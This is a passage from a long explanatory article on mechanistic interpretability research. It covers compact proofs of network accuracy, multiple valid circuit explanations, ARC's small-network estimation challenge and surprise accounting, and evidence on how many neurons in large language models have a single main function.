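The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The last two proofs take about the same number of operations here, but the simplified one would grow more slowly as the network gets larger.

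Gross and colleagues also found that better understanding can raise the guarantee without lengthening the proof. A program that calculates the worst case for two parts of the network separately may use 5 for an input number in one part and 40 for the same number in the other. Knowing which part hardly varies with one of its inputs avoids most of this problem. Without that knowledge, the 70.2% guarantee falls to 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

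Across the 151 networks, the more completely a single pattern described a network's attention scores, the higher its guarantee tended to be for a given type of proof. Even where this trend was clearest, it explained only 41% of the variation.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In one network, multiplying out these remainders changed the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the true error is harmless.

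Multiplying the matrices takes too many operations for the shortest proofs, so the program has to bound the error from each matrix separately. The largest singular values of the four leftover matrices are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which gives a bound of 43. A measure of matrix size that takes less computation gives 2,732, more than the entire range of scores from 0 to 63. These bounds assume that each matrix amplifies the errors that the previous one made largest. Noise rarely lines up like this, but proving that it doesn't requires either a separate argument or the full multiplication. A more careful method lowered the bound to 5.67.

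A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody knows a short argument for why the errors stay small. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no such argument exists. The 0% guarantees for group operations are ambiguous in the same way. A mechanistic estimate, by contrast, calculates the likely accuracy from the weights without guaranteeing it.

### Many explanations of one network

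More than one explanation can pass the same strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

They first ran every possible part of the network as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations and each other. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

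For example, if a neuron computes max(0, A + B), its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if every activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5. The interpretation of the neurons in the next layer must be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations of interpretations but leaves many.

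Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly and could not be simplified. Both algorithms had such matches, so this test, though stricter than ablation, did not single out one algorithm.

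As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

The setup probably accounts for part of this. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behavior to match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Requiring every neuron to be a logic gate also creates choices that describing neurons as sums would avoid. In the example above, "the neuron computes A + B" covers both readings. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

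One response to finding several valid explanations is to prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left several candidates, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Another response is that having several valid explanations does no harm if people can use each one to predict and control what the network does. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

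*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this second reply. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, the same tests detected the difference.

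*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reached the opposite result. It varied analysis choices that researchers could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Multiple explanations are therefore harmless only if they make the same predictions for new inputs and interventions, which researchers have to test in each case. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, predict different errors once most of the frequencies are gone.

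### Different networks for the same task

Even a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another with the same performance. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much networks differ internally, which they call solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activations from each step into the next. The four tasks included remembering a value to compare it with a later one, and producing a steady wave.

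For each setting, they trained 50 networks to a similar low error. They then compared the networks' weights, ignoring the order of the neurons, and the way their activity changed over time. They also compared the outputs on sequences twice as long as those used in training. Four factors changed the spread:

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Outputs on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More similar | More different | More similar |
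| Stronger feature learning | More similar | More different | More different |
| More neurons | More similar | More similar | More similar |
| Penalty favoring sparse or simpler weights | More similar | More similar | More similar |

In feature learning, training changes what the neurons respond to instead of mainly using their initial random responses. It moves the weights further from their starting values, which may explain why the weights of different networks end up further apart even as the networks' activity becomes more alike. Huang and Rajan kept the strength of feature learning constant when they added neurons, because wider networks otherwise tend to rely more on their random initialization.

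The result for wider networks is compatible with that of Méloux and colleagues, who found more explanations in larger networks, because adding neurons can make separately trained networks more alike while also giving each one more parts that can be described in different ways. Both studies found that more demanding tasks narrow the possibilities, except in the weights.

A task may have several solutions even if the networks trained on it show similar activity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalized each new one if the activity of earlier networks could predict its own. This produced solutions that ordinary training had missed. These networks held information in constantly changing patterns of activity rather than stable ones, and some did better on difficult inputs unlike those in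 training. An algorithm that appears in every ordinarily trained network may therefore just be the one that training finds most easily.

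## Why do some networks with a few hundred weights resist explanation?

Researchers have worked out most of the algorithm in networks with more than 100,000 weights that add modulo 113, but they have not done so for a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The smaller network comes from *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers for simple tasks from the Alignment Research Center, which tries to predict what networks will do from their weights. The networks in the collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that the center's researchers think they more or less understand has 32.

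These networks are hard to explain partly because the center uses a stricter standard for explanations than most of the work described so far. An explanation has to produce a number for how often the network is right.

### Explanations that produce a number

A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's accuracy or loss from its weights, and it can be very crude. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, the center counts even an estimate of 10% accuracy, made before any analysis, as mechanistic.

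Such an estimate can't rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies this rule to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. Even if two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, a researcher has to derive any general correlation from the weights. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" beyond rules and examples like these.

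The Alignment Research Center judges mechanistic estimates in two ways, the more practical of which is to compare them with sampling. Running a network on more random inputs measures its accuracy more precisely but takes more computation. A good mechanistic estimate should come at least as close to the true accuracy with the same amount of computation. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Competing with sampling* that such an estimate always exists, given suitable information about the network's structure.

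The stricter way is surprise accounting, which asks how much of a coincidence the network's performance still is once one has the explanation. It measures coincidences in bits. An event with a probability of ½ carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

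The first part counts the facts that the explanation relies on but doesn't explain, such as a certain weight being positive. The second measures how unlikely the performance would be given only the explanation.

Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs and looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

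| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. The final explanation requires checking 23 details of the circuit but leaves no surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true.

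The center considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is no higher than the amount of selection that went into the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights did the task equally well, training supplied about 40 bits of selection. An explanation with a much higher total probably misses a pattern. The explanation doesn't have to be elegant, so a lookup table is good enough for a network that has memorized facts, unless another explanation has a lower total.

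### Ten weights

The networks for the second-largest number read their input one number at a time. For each number x, they update the list of activations h, which starts at zero:

new h = max(0, W·h + v·x)

Here v contains one input weight per neuron, and W contains the weights between the neurons. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network has no biases.

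The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The researchers' analysis let them build a perfect version by hand:

new h₁ = max(0, x − h₁ + h₂)

new h₂ = max(0, −x + h₁ − h₂)

The score for the first position is h₁ − h₂, and the score for the second is h₂ − h₁. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the activations are 5 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. After the first step, the two neurons store the first number as an opposed pair, like max(0, x) and max(0, −x) in the discussion of the feature decoder. After the second step, they store the difference between the two numbers in the same way.

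The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights have other sizes. The researchers proved that the second score minus the first always has the form

a₀·x₀ − a₁·x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and both coefficients are positive. The coefficients depend on which neurons are active, and there are six cases. In four of them, only one neuron is active at the end, and the answer is right as long as a certain one of the coefficients is the larger. In the other two, both neurons are active. These two cases include all the close calls, where the numbers are nearly equal, so the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal too. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048.

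The error rate follows from geometry. If one plots the two numbers as a point in the plane, the network should change its answer at the line where they are equal. It actually changes its answer at a line that is tilted by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Between the two lines lie two thin wedges, on opposite sides of the origin, with a combined angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the network is wrong in a fraction

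1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

of cases. This is very close to the measured error rate. The estimate took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What one has to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
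| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four simple cases | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in both remaining cases | 22 |

The center thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits as well, since it probably had to make the coefficients match. Its researchers are therefore fairly comfortable saying they fully understand this network.

### Why checking every case stops working

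This analysis covered every combination of active and inactive neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. For 16 neurons and ten input numbers, there are 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable combinations. Most never occur, but checking the rest would still add far more bits of surprise than it takes to store the weights. Storing 432 weights at 32 bits each takes about 14,000 bits, and an explanation above that limit would be longer than the network itself.

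The network with 32 weights has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The center would not accept a pure case-by-case analysis of a network this deep. Its researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced the number of separate checks. They made two estimates, which use these symmetries to different degrees, need different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The researchers are less sure that they fully understand this network than they are with the smaller one, but they understood it well enough to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

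### Five readable neurons out of sixteen

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here, the researchers looked for neurons whose behavior they could describe. They first rescaled the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, and noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

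new h₂ = h₂ + h₄

new h₄ = max(0, x − (h₂ + h₄))

One can simplify the second line with an identity that holds for any two numbers:

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

If R is the sum h₂ + h₄ before the network reads a number x, the update sets h₂ to R and h₄ to max(x, R) − R, so the new sum is max(x, R). Since the sum starts at zero, it is always the largest number so far, or zero if none was positive. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it.

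Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair:

new h₇ = max(0, h₂ + h₄ − x)

new h₆ = max(0, h₂ − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. Neuron 6 does the same for the maximum without the second-latest number, because h₂ does not yet reflect that number.

Neuron 1 combines all four:

new h₁ = max(0, h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

Let p be the number before x, and let L be the largest number up to and including p, excluding the one just before p. Then h₂ + h₄ is R, h₇ is R − p, and h₆ is L − p, so h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ = R + (L − p) − (R − p) = L. Neuron 1 therefore measures how far the latest number falls below the largest earlier number, not counting the third-latest.

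With the numbers 0.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1, these equations give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, neurons 7 and 6 are both at 0.3, so leaving out the third number doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 is at zero, so leaving out the second number does change it. The second number, 1.4, must therefore be the largest.

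The maximum of all the numbers except one equals the second-largest number exactly when the number left out is the largest. The researchers used this fact to build a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time.

As in modular addition, the right description makes these neurons look much simpler. Neuron 1 depends on nearly every number in the sequence, but one short phrase describes what it computes.

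### From features to accuracy

None of this shows how often the trained network is right. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The handmade network has six more neurons than the trained one, so their neurons can't correspond one to one. The trained network might approximate some of the missing maxima by sharing neurons among them, as networks with scarce neurons do in other tasks, but this is a guess.

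The equations for the five readable neurons are also approximate, because they use 1 or 0 for weights that are only close to those values. Neuron 1 receives the errors of the four neurons that feed into it. The researchers have not calculated how these errors add up, but they find that the errors matter more for more complex neurons.

Using the handmade network's 99% as an estimate of the trained network's accuracy gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. By a simple calculation, running the trained network on about 33 random sequences gives a typical error of the same size, and using 10,000 sequences reduces it to about 0.2 points. The larger sample takes roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, so it is hard for another method to do better than sampling.

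The Alignment Research Center has set an open challenge to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, with an error no larger than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. A single accurate estimate would not count because it could be a lucky guess, so the center suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. For most of the larger networks in its collection, the center would consider success a major breakthrough.

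### What readers found

Two readers posted analyses of the network in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that what each receives from the other neurons is close to

a·M + b·max(0, S)

where M is the largest number so far and S is the second largest. The coefficients a and b differ between neurons and depend on how long ago M appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, or about 95% in some subsets of the data.

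The center's equations predict this for three of the four neurons. Neuron 6, for example, receives the largest number before the latest one. That number is M, or S if M is the latest. The fit for neuron 8 is new. But the reader had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

The other reader, Keane, looked at the whole network and found that almost every ablation hurt its accuracy badly. Unlike the feature decoders, this network seems to have no idle neurons. Single ablations can mislead for the reasons given earlier, and they are even harder to interpret in a recurrent network because removing a neuron disturbs every later step.

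When Keane kept only the two largest inputs, the two that matter for the task, and set the rest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors therefore come from interference by the other eight inputs.

Keane describes the answer as a combination of two signals. The 16 activations form a point in a 16-dimensional space, and this point moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence. The output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. But suppose the two largest numbers are in positions 3 and 7. The right answer is 7 if the largest number came first and 3 if it came second, so the network also has to represent their order. It does this by shifting the point by about a quarter of the size of the main signal, which raises the score of one position and lowers that of the other.

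Keane then used switching patterns, which record which neurons are active at each step. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is linear, and one can multiply the weights of all the steps into one effective linear map, like the one for the polysemantic neurons of the feature decoder. The patterns were quite stable after a large input. However, each combination of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers has its own map, so ten positions require 90 maps.

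These maps behave differently depending on the order of the two numbers. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, but a single direction accounts for 87–93% when it comes second. The later steps also amplify signals much more when the largest number comes second. It is not clear how this fits with Keane's earlier finding that the main spiral has the same shape in both cases.

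The post's author asked whether Keane could use the analysis to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane thought this was close, and later posted code that calculates the final activations for known switching patterns, but no estimate. An estimate would still require predicting the switching patterns from the weights and calculating how often the eight smaller numbers change the answer. The second step is essential because the network makes no errors without those eight numbers.

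### A larger network that was easier to explain

In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged other researchers to explain two trained networks, an image classifier and a transformer, and to find the rules that produced their training labels. The transformer labels pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1 and is right for 98.6% of all pairs. Its layer of 1,024 neurons alone has more than 260,000 weights.

Two researchers worked out most of the transformer's mechanism in about 24 hours. Its attention hardly matters, since the network was still right for 92.7% of pairs when they fixed attention at its average. For each number, the network stores how far that number shifts the activations along two directions. The neurons then compute an AND, so the label is 1 if the activations pass a threshold in both directions. This description matched 91.5% of the full network's answers. When the researchers tested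 it with causal scrubbing, accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%.

They did not find the rule behind the labels, and argued that nobody could read it from the weights because the network had never learned it. They thought the network had memorized the training examples in compressed form and labeled other pairs by their similarity to those examples. Casper declared the challenge solved, with a qualification.

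Another researcher later argued that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. In a grid of the labels with a row for each first number, every row has one to three stretches of equal labels. The neurons seem to produce these stretches by favoring one label across a whole row or from one side of it. With all but four of its 1,024 neurons set to zero, the network gave the same answer as before for 98.7% of pairs. The researcher also built a transformer by hand that uses a similar method and reproduces the original rule perfectly, though this doesn't prove that the trained network works the same way.

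As with the networks that combine rearrangements of cards, experiments supported both explanations. The explanations may be partly compatible, since the network could use such stretches and have memorized roughly where each one ends.

The comparison suggests that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Casper's transformer has 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them, and information passes through its neurons only once. The network with 432 weights accepts any ten numbers and feeds its activations back into the same neurons at every step, so small errors in a description can grow.

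Regular networks are also easier to explain. The network with 50 neurons and 100 features has 10,000 weights, but three numbers and a list of codewords describe it well because all its features play the same role. In the network trained to find the second-largest number, the five neurons with known functions update in four different ways, and no simple rule is known for the rest.

### Estimates for untrained networks

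No person or AI agent appears to have published a solution to the challenge since January 2026. The Alignment Research Center has made progress on networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of an untrained network with several layers of neurons, without running the network on any input. The method starts by assuming that the activations follow bell curves, then tracks the most important deviations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

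The method works because the many random weights in a wide layer largely average out. Training can make specific deviations from that average important, but the method doesn't account for them. The 432-weight network is also a bad fit because it has only 16 neurons and its ten steps act like ten layers. AIcrowd, which organized a contest on this problem with the center, notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest used only random networks. Its organizers call methods for trained networks the ultimate goal, but "remarkably hard".

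In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who leads ARC, is confident that all such behavior has an explanation, but sees a "less than 50-50" chance that finding it is about as easy as training the network. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success.

### Is the standard too strict?

One can object that most uses of interpretability don't require an estimate of accuracy, let alone one that beats sampling. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has turned from full reverse-engineering to more practical goals.

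Partial explanations can be useful. The first solvers of Casper's transformer correctly predicted that the network with fixed attention would make its mistakes near the thresholds of the two directions. Keane's experiment with the two largest numbers shows where the 432-weight network's errors come from, although it doesn't predict how many there are.

The center set its standard mainly because sampling fails for rare events. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing this failure once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each probability separately from about a million samples and multiply the three. An explanation that covers only most of the network's behavior could easily leave out such a failure.

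The standard is also less strict than others in some respects. It doesn't require a proof, so an estimate can treat unexplained remainders as random. For the small transformers that output the largest of four numbers, the Alignment Research Center reports that such estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than compact proofs are. The standard also doesn't require that a person understand the explanation. Neyman and colleagues expect that explanations of large networks may be as long and as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would turn them into estimates. A network could therefore meet the center's standard even if nobody had reverse-engineered it into a procedure that a person can follow.

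The 432-weight network would remain largely unexplained even under a looser standard. The center already regards matching sampling as easier than full understanding, and the explanation of this network achieves neither. Even by the ordinary standards of interpretability, most of its neurons have only a rough description. Nobody needs a mechanistic estimate for this network, though, because it fails in almost one case out of 20, and sampling can measure that rate with little compute. The network is useful as a test for methods that would have to work on failures too rare to sample.

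## Do findings from small networks hold in large language models?

Some findings from small networks may hold in large language models, but the evidence is indirect. Several groups reported in 2026 that most neurons in large language models have one main function, which makes these models look more like the monosemantic decoders than researchers had expected. None of the groups tested whether the remaining unexplained neurons share a linear correction, as those in the feature decoder do.

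### Four assumptions that may fail

The explanation of the decoder relies on conditions that a language model may not meet:

| Assumption | Feature decoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The features are known | The experimenter generates all 512 | Nobody has a list |
| The features are independent | They coincide only by chance | Related concepts appear in the same texts |
| There is one layer of neurons | Neurons read only the input | There are dozens of layers, and each depends on the earlier ones |
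| There are more neurons than features | 1,024 neurons for 512 features | Probably the reverse |

Without a list of features, nobody can calculate the score that Jermyn and colleagues used to pick out the monosemantic neurons.

The decoder's features are independent, and no two are more alike in meaning than any other two, so a decoder neuron that represents several features always combines unrelated ones. In a language model with too few neurons, training can instead produce neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

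The toy features are also absent from most inputs, but some properties of text are not. Every book has a language, for example, so a toy model could include "is in French" as a sparse feature, but not "language" itself.

When the decoder results appeared in 2022, a reader questioned the assumption that networks have spare neurons. Jermyn and colleagues replied that they also expected real networks to have more features than neurons. But they thought it might be possible to give a network more neurons than *important* features, by using only some of the neurons on each input so that the extra ones add little computation. They were unsure what would happen to the less important features.

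Many large models now use a design of this kind, the mixture of experts. It divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few experts for each token.

### Neurons with one main job

Earlier attempts to interpret the neurons of language models had mostly failed. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0.

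Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now gives a far higher estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The estimate counts "poles" instead of neurons, because neurons in such models can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. It passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth variant of the ReLU and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other sum is 2, and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate is −3, the activation is close to zero in both cases.

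A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. Positive and negative activations, the neuron's two poles, therefore push the residual stream in opposite directions. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

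Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately makes neurons look somewhat less polysemantic. A neuron that responds to one concept with positive activations and to an unrelated one with negative activations is still polysemantic, even though each sign corresponds to a single concept.

A neuron that mainly detects one thing can also respond weakly to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Cammarata thinks such related responses account for most of what still looks like polysemanticity, and calls the process behind them recursive generalization. One neuron at first detected only the letters "iy". During training it began to respond to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combined unrelated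 things.

Better evidence comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now interpretable. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly interpretable too. The smaller ones had neurons for more general concepts, rather than for mixtures of unrelated ones.

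This suggests that toy models with independent features are a poor guide to what happens when a network trained on real images has too few neurons. It doesn't contradict the toy model results, since independent features have no related features to merge with.

The percentages for language models are less certain. Cammarata calls them preliminary, and they depend on the minimum activation that counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The closer checks covered only small samples.

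### Jobs defined by circuits

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Setting activations to zero is less misleading here than in the earlier ablation examples, because the activations removed were already weak.

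To count a neuron's functions, the researchers traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire on a given text and which later neurons its output affected. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Firings on seemingly unrelated texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

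AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely comes close to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, a neuron was ablated and its strong activations were replaced with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could undo. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

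These results mostly concern strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, since the model depends more on a neuron when it fires more strongly.

### Jobs defined by output

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, fires on a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Both times, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

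Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this example to argue that researchers should look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same list of output weights, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens, then tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

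By this measure, the "John" neuron has one function, although the texts that activate it cover two unrelated topics. The measure only counts unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time.

The decoder's remaining polysemantic neurons would fail this test whenever they fire, because each contributes to the outputs of hundreds of features. If such neurons were common in language models, Shone and Dunlap would probably have found more than 1%, unless the J-lens gives no clear reading for them.

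### How many neurons a task needs

A model's neurons can be readable even if no small group of them explains any behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents".

They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, then kept the neurons that contributed most and set all others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and setting only those neurons to their average activation removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

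Earlier comparisons favored learned features over neurons, partly because they used a layer's outputs to the residual stream instead of its neurons' activations. Each output is a sum over all neurons in the layer. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs.

Arora and colleagues do not count jobs at all. A neuron that helps with verbs could do something unrelated in other sentences.

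Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in the same model without choosing tasks in advance. For each of ten million texts, they identified the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted next word. They then grouped neurons that often appeared together and tested the groups on new texts. A group passed if ablating it clearly changed the prediction, and if ablating nearly all other neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction.

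One group of six neurons, in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if two predictions are identical. The median divergence was 4.99 when they removed the six neurons and 0.05 when they kept the six and removed nearly everything else in those layers.

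Removing any one of the six neurons had little effect, even though one of them could perform most of the group's function alone. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the group. Some groups lack such backups, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts, compared to about 3% for random groups. A single group explained twelve or more layers for only 3.3% of texts. The true figures could be higher, because the search can miss groups. Still, being able to read individual neurons is far from being able to explain the model. Even if 90% of poles have one main function, researchers have not yet found a small group of neurons that explains most predictions.

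### A smaller share but a larger number

The result that 7.8% of the expert neurons nearly suffice comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, which measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

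| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai needed almost a thousand times as many neurons in the larger Granite model as the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed in a Llama model of about the same size. This is largely because the two experiments preserved different things. Arora and colleagues preserved one choice between two verb forms and kept all other neurons at their average values. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to keep predicting ordinary text almost as well as before. So a narrow behavior can have a small circuit even if a full account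 of a single prediction would involve more than 100,000 neurons.

The 7.8% figure also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

In mixtures of experts, neurons may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai sorted the tokens of two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

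These numbers don't measure what the neurons represent. A neuron can fire rarely and still combine unrelated concepts, so the test does not directly contradict the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans to study that claim separately.

### Which texts the neurons are tested on

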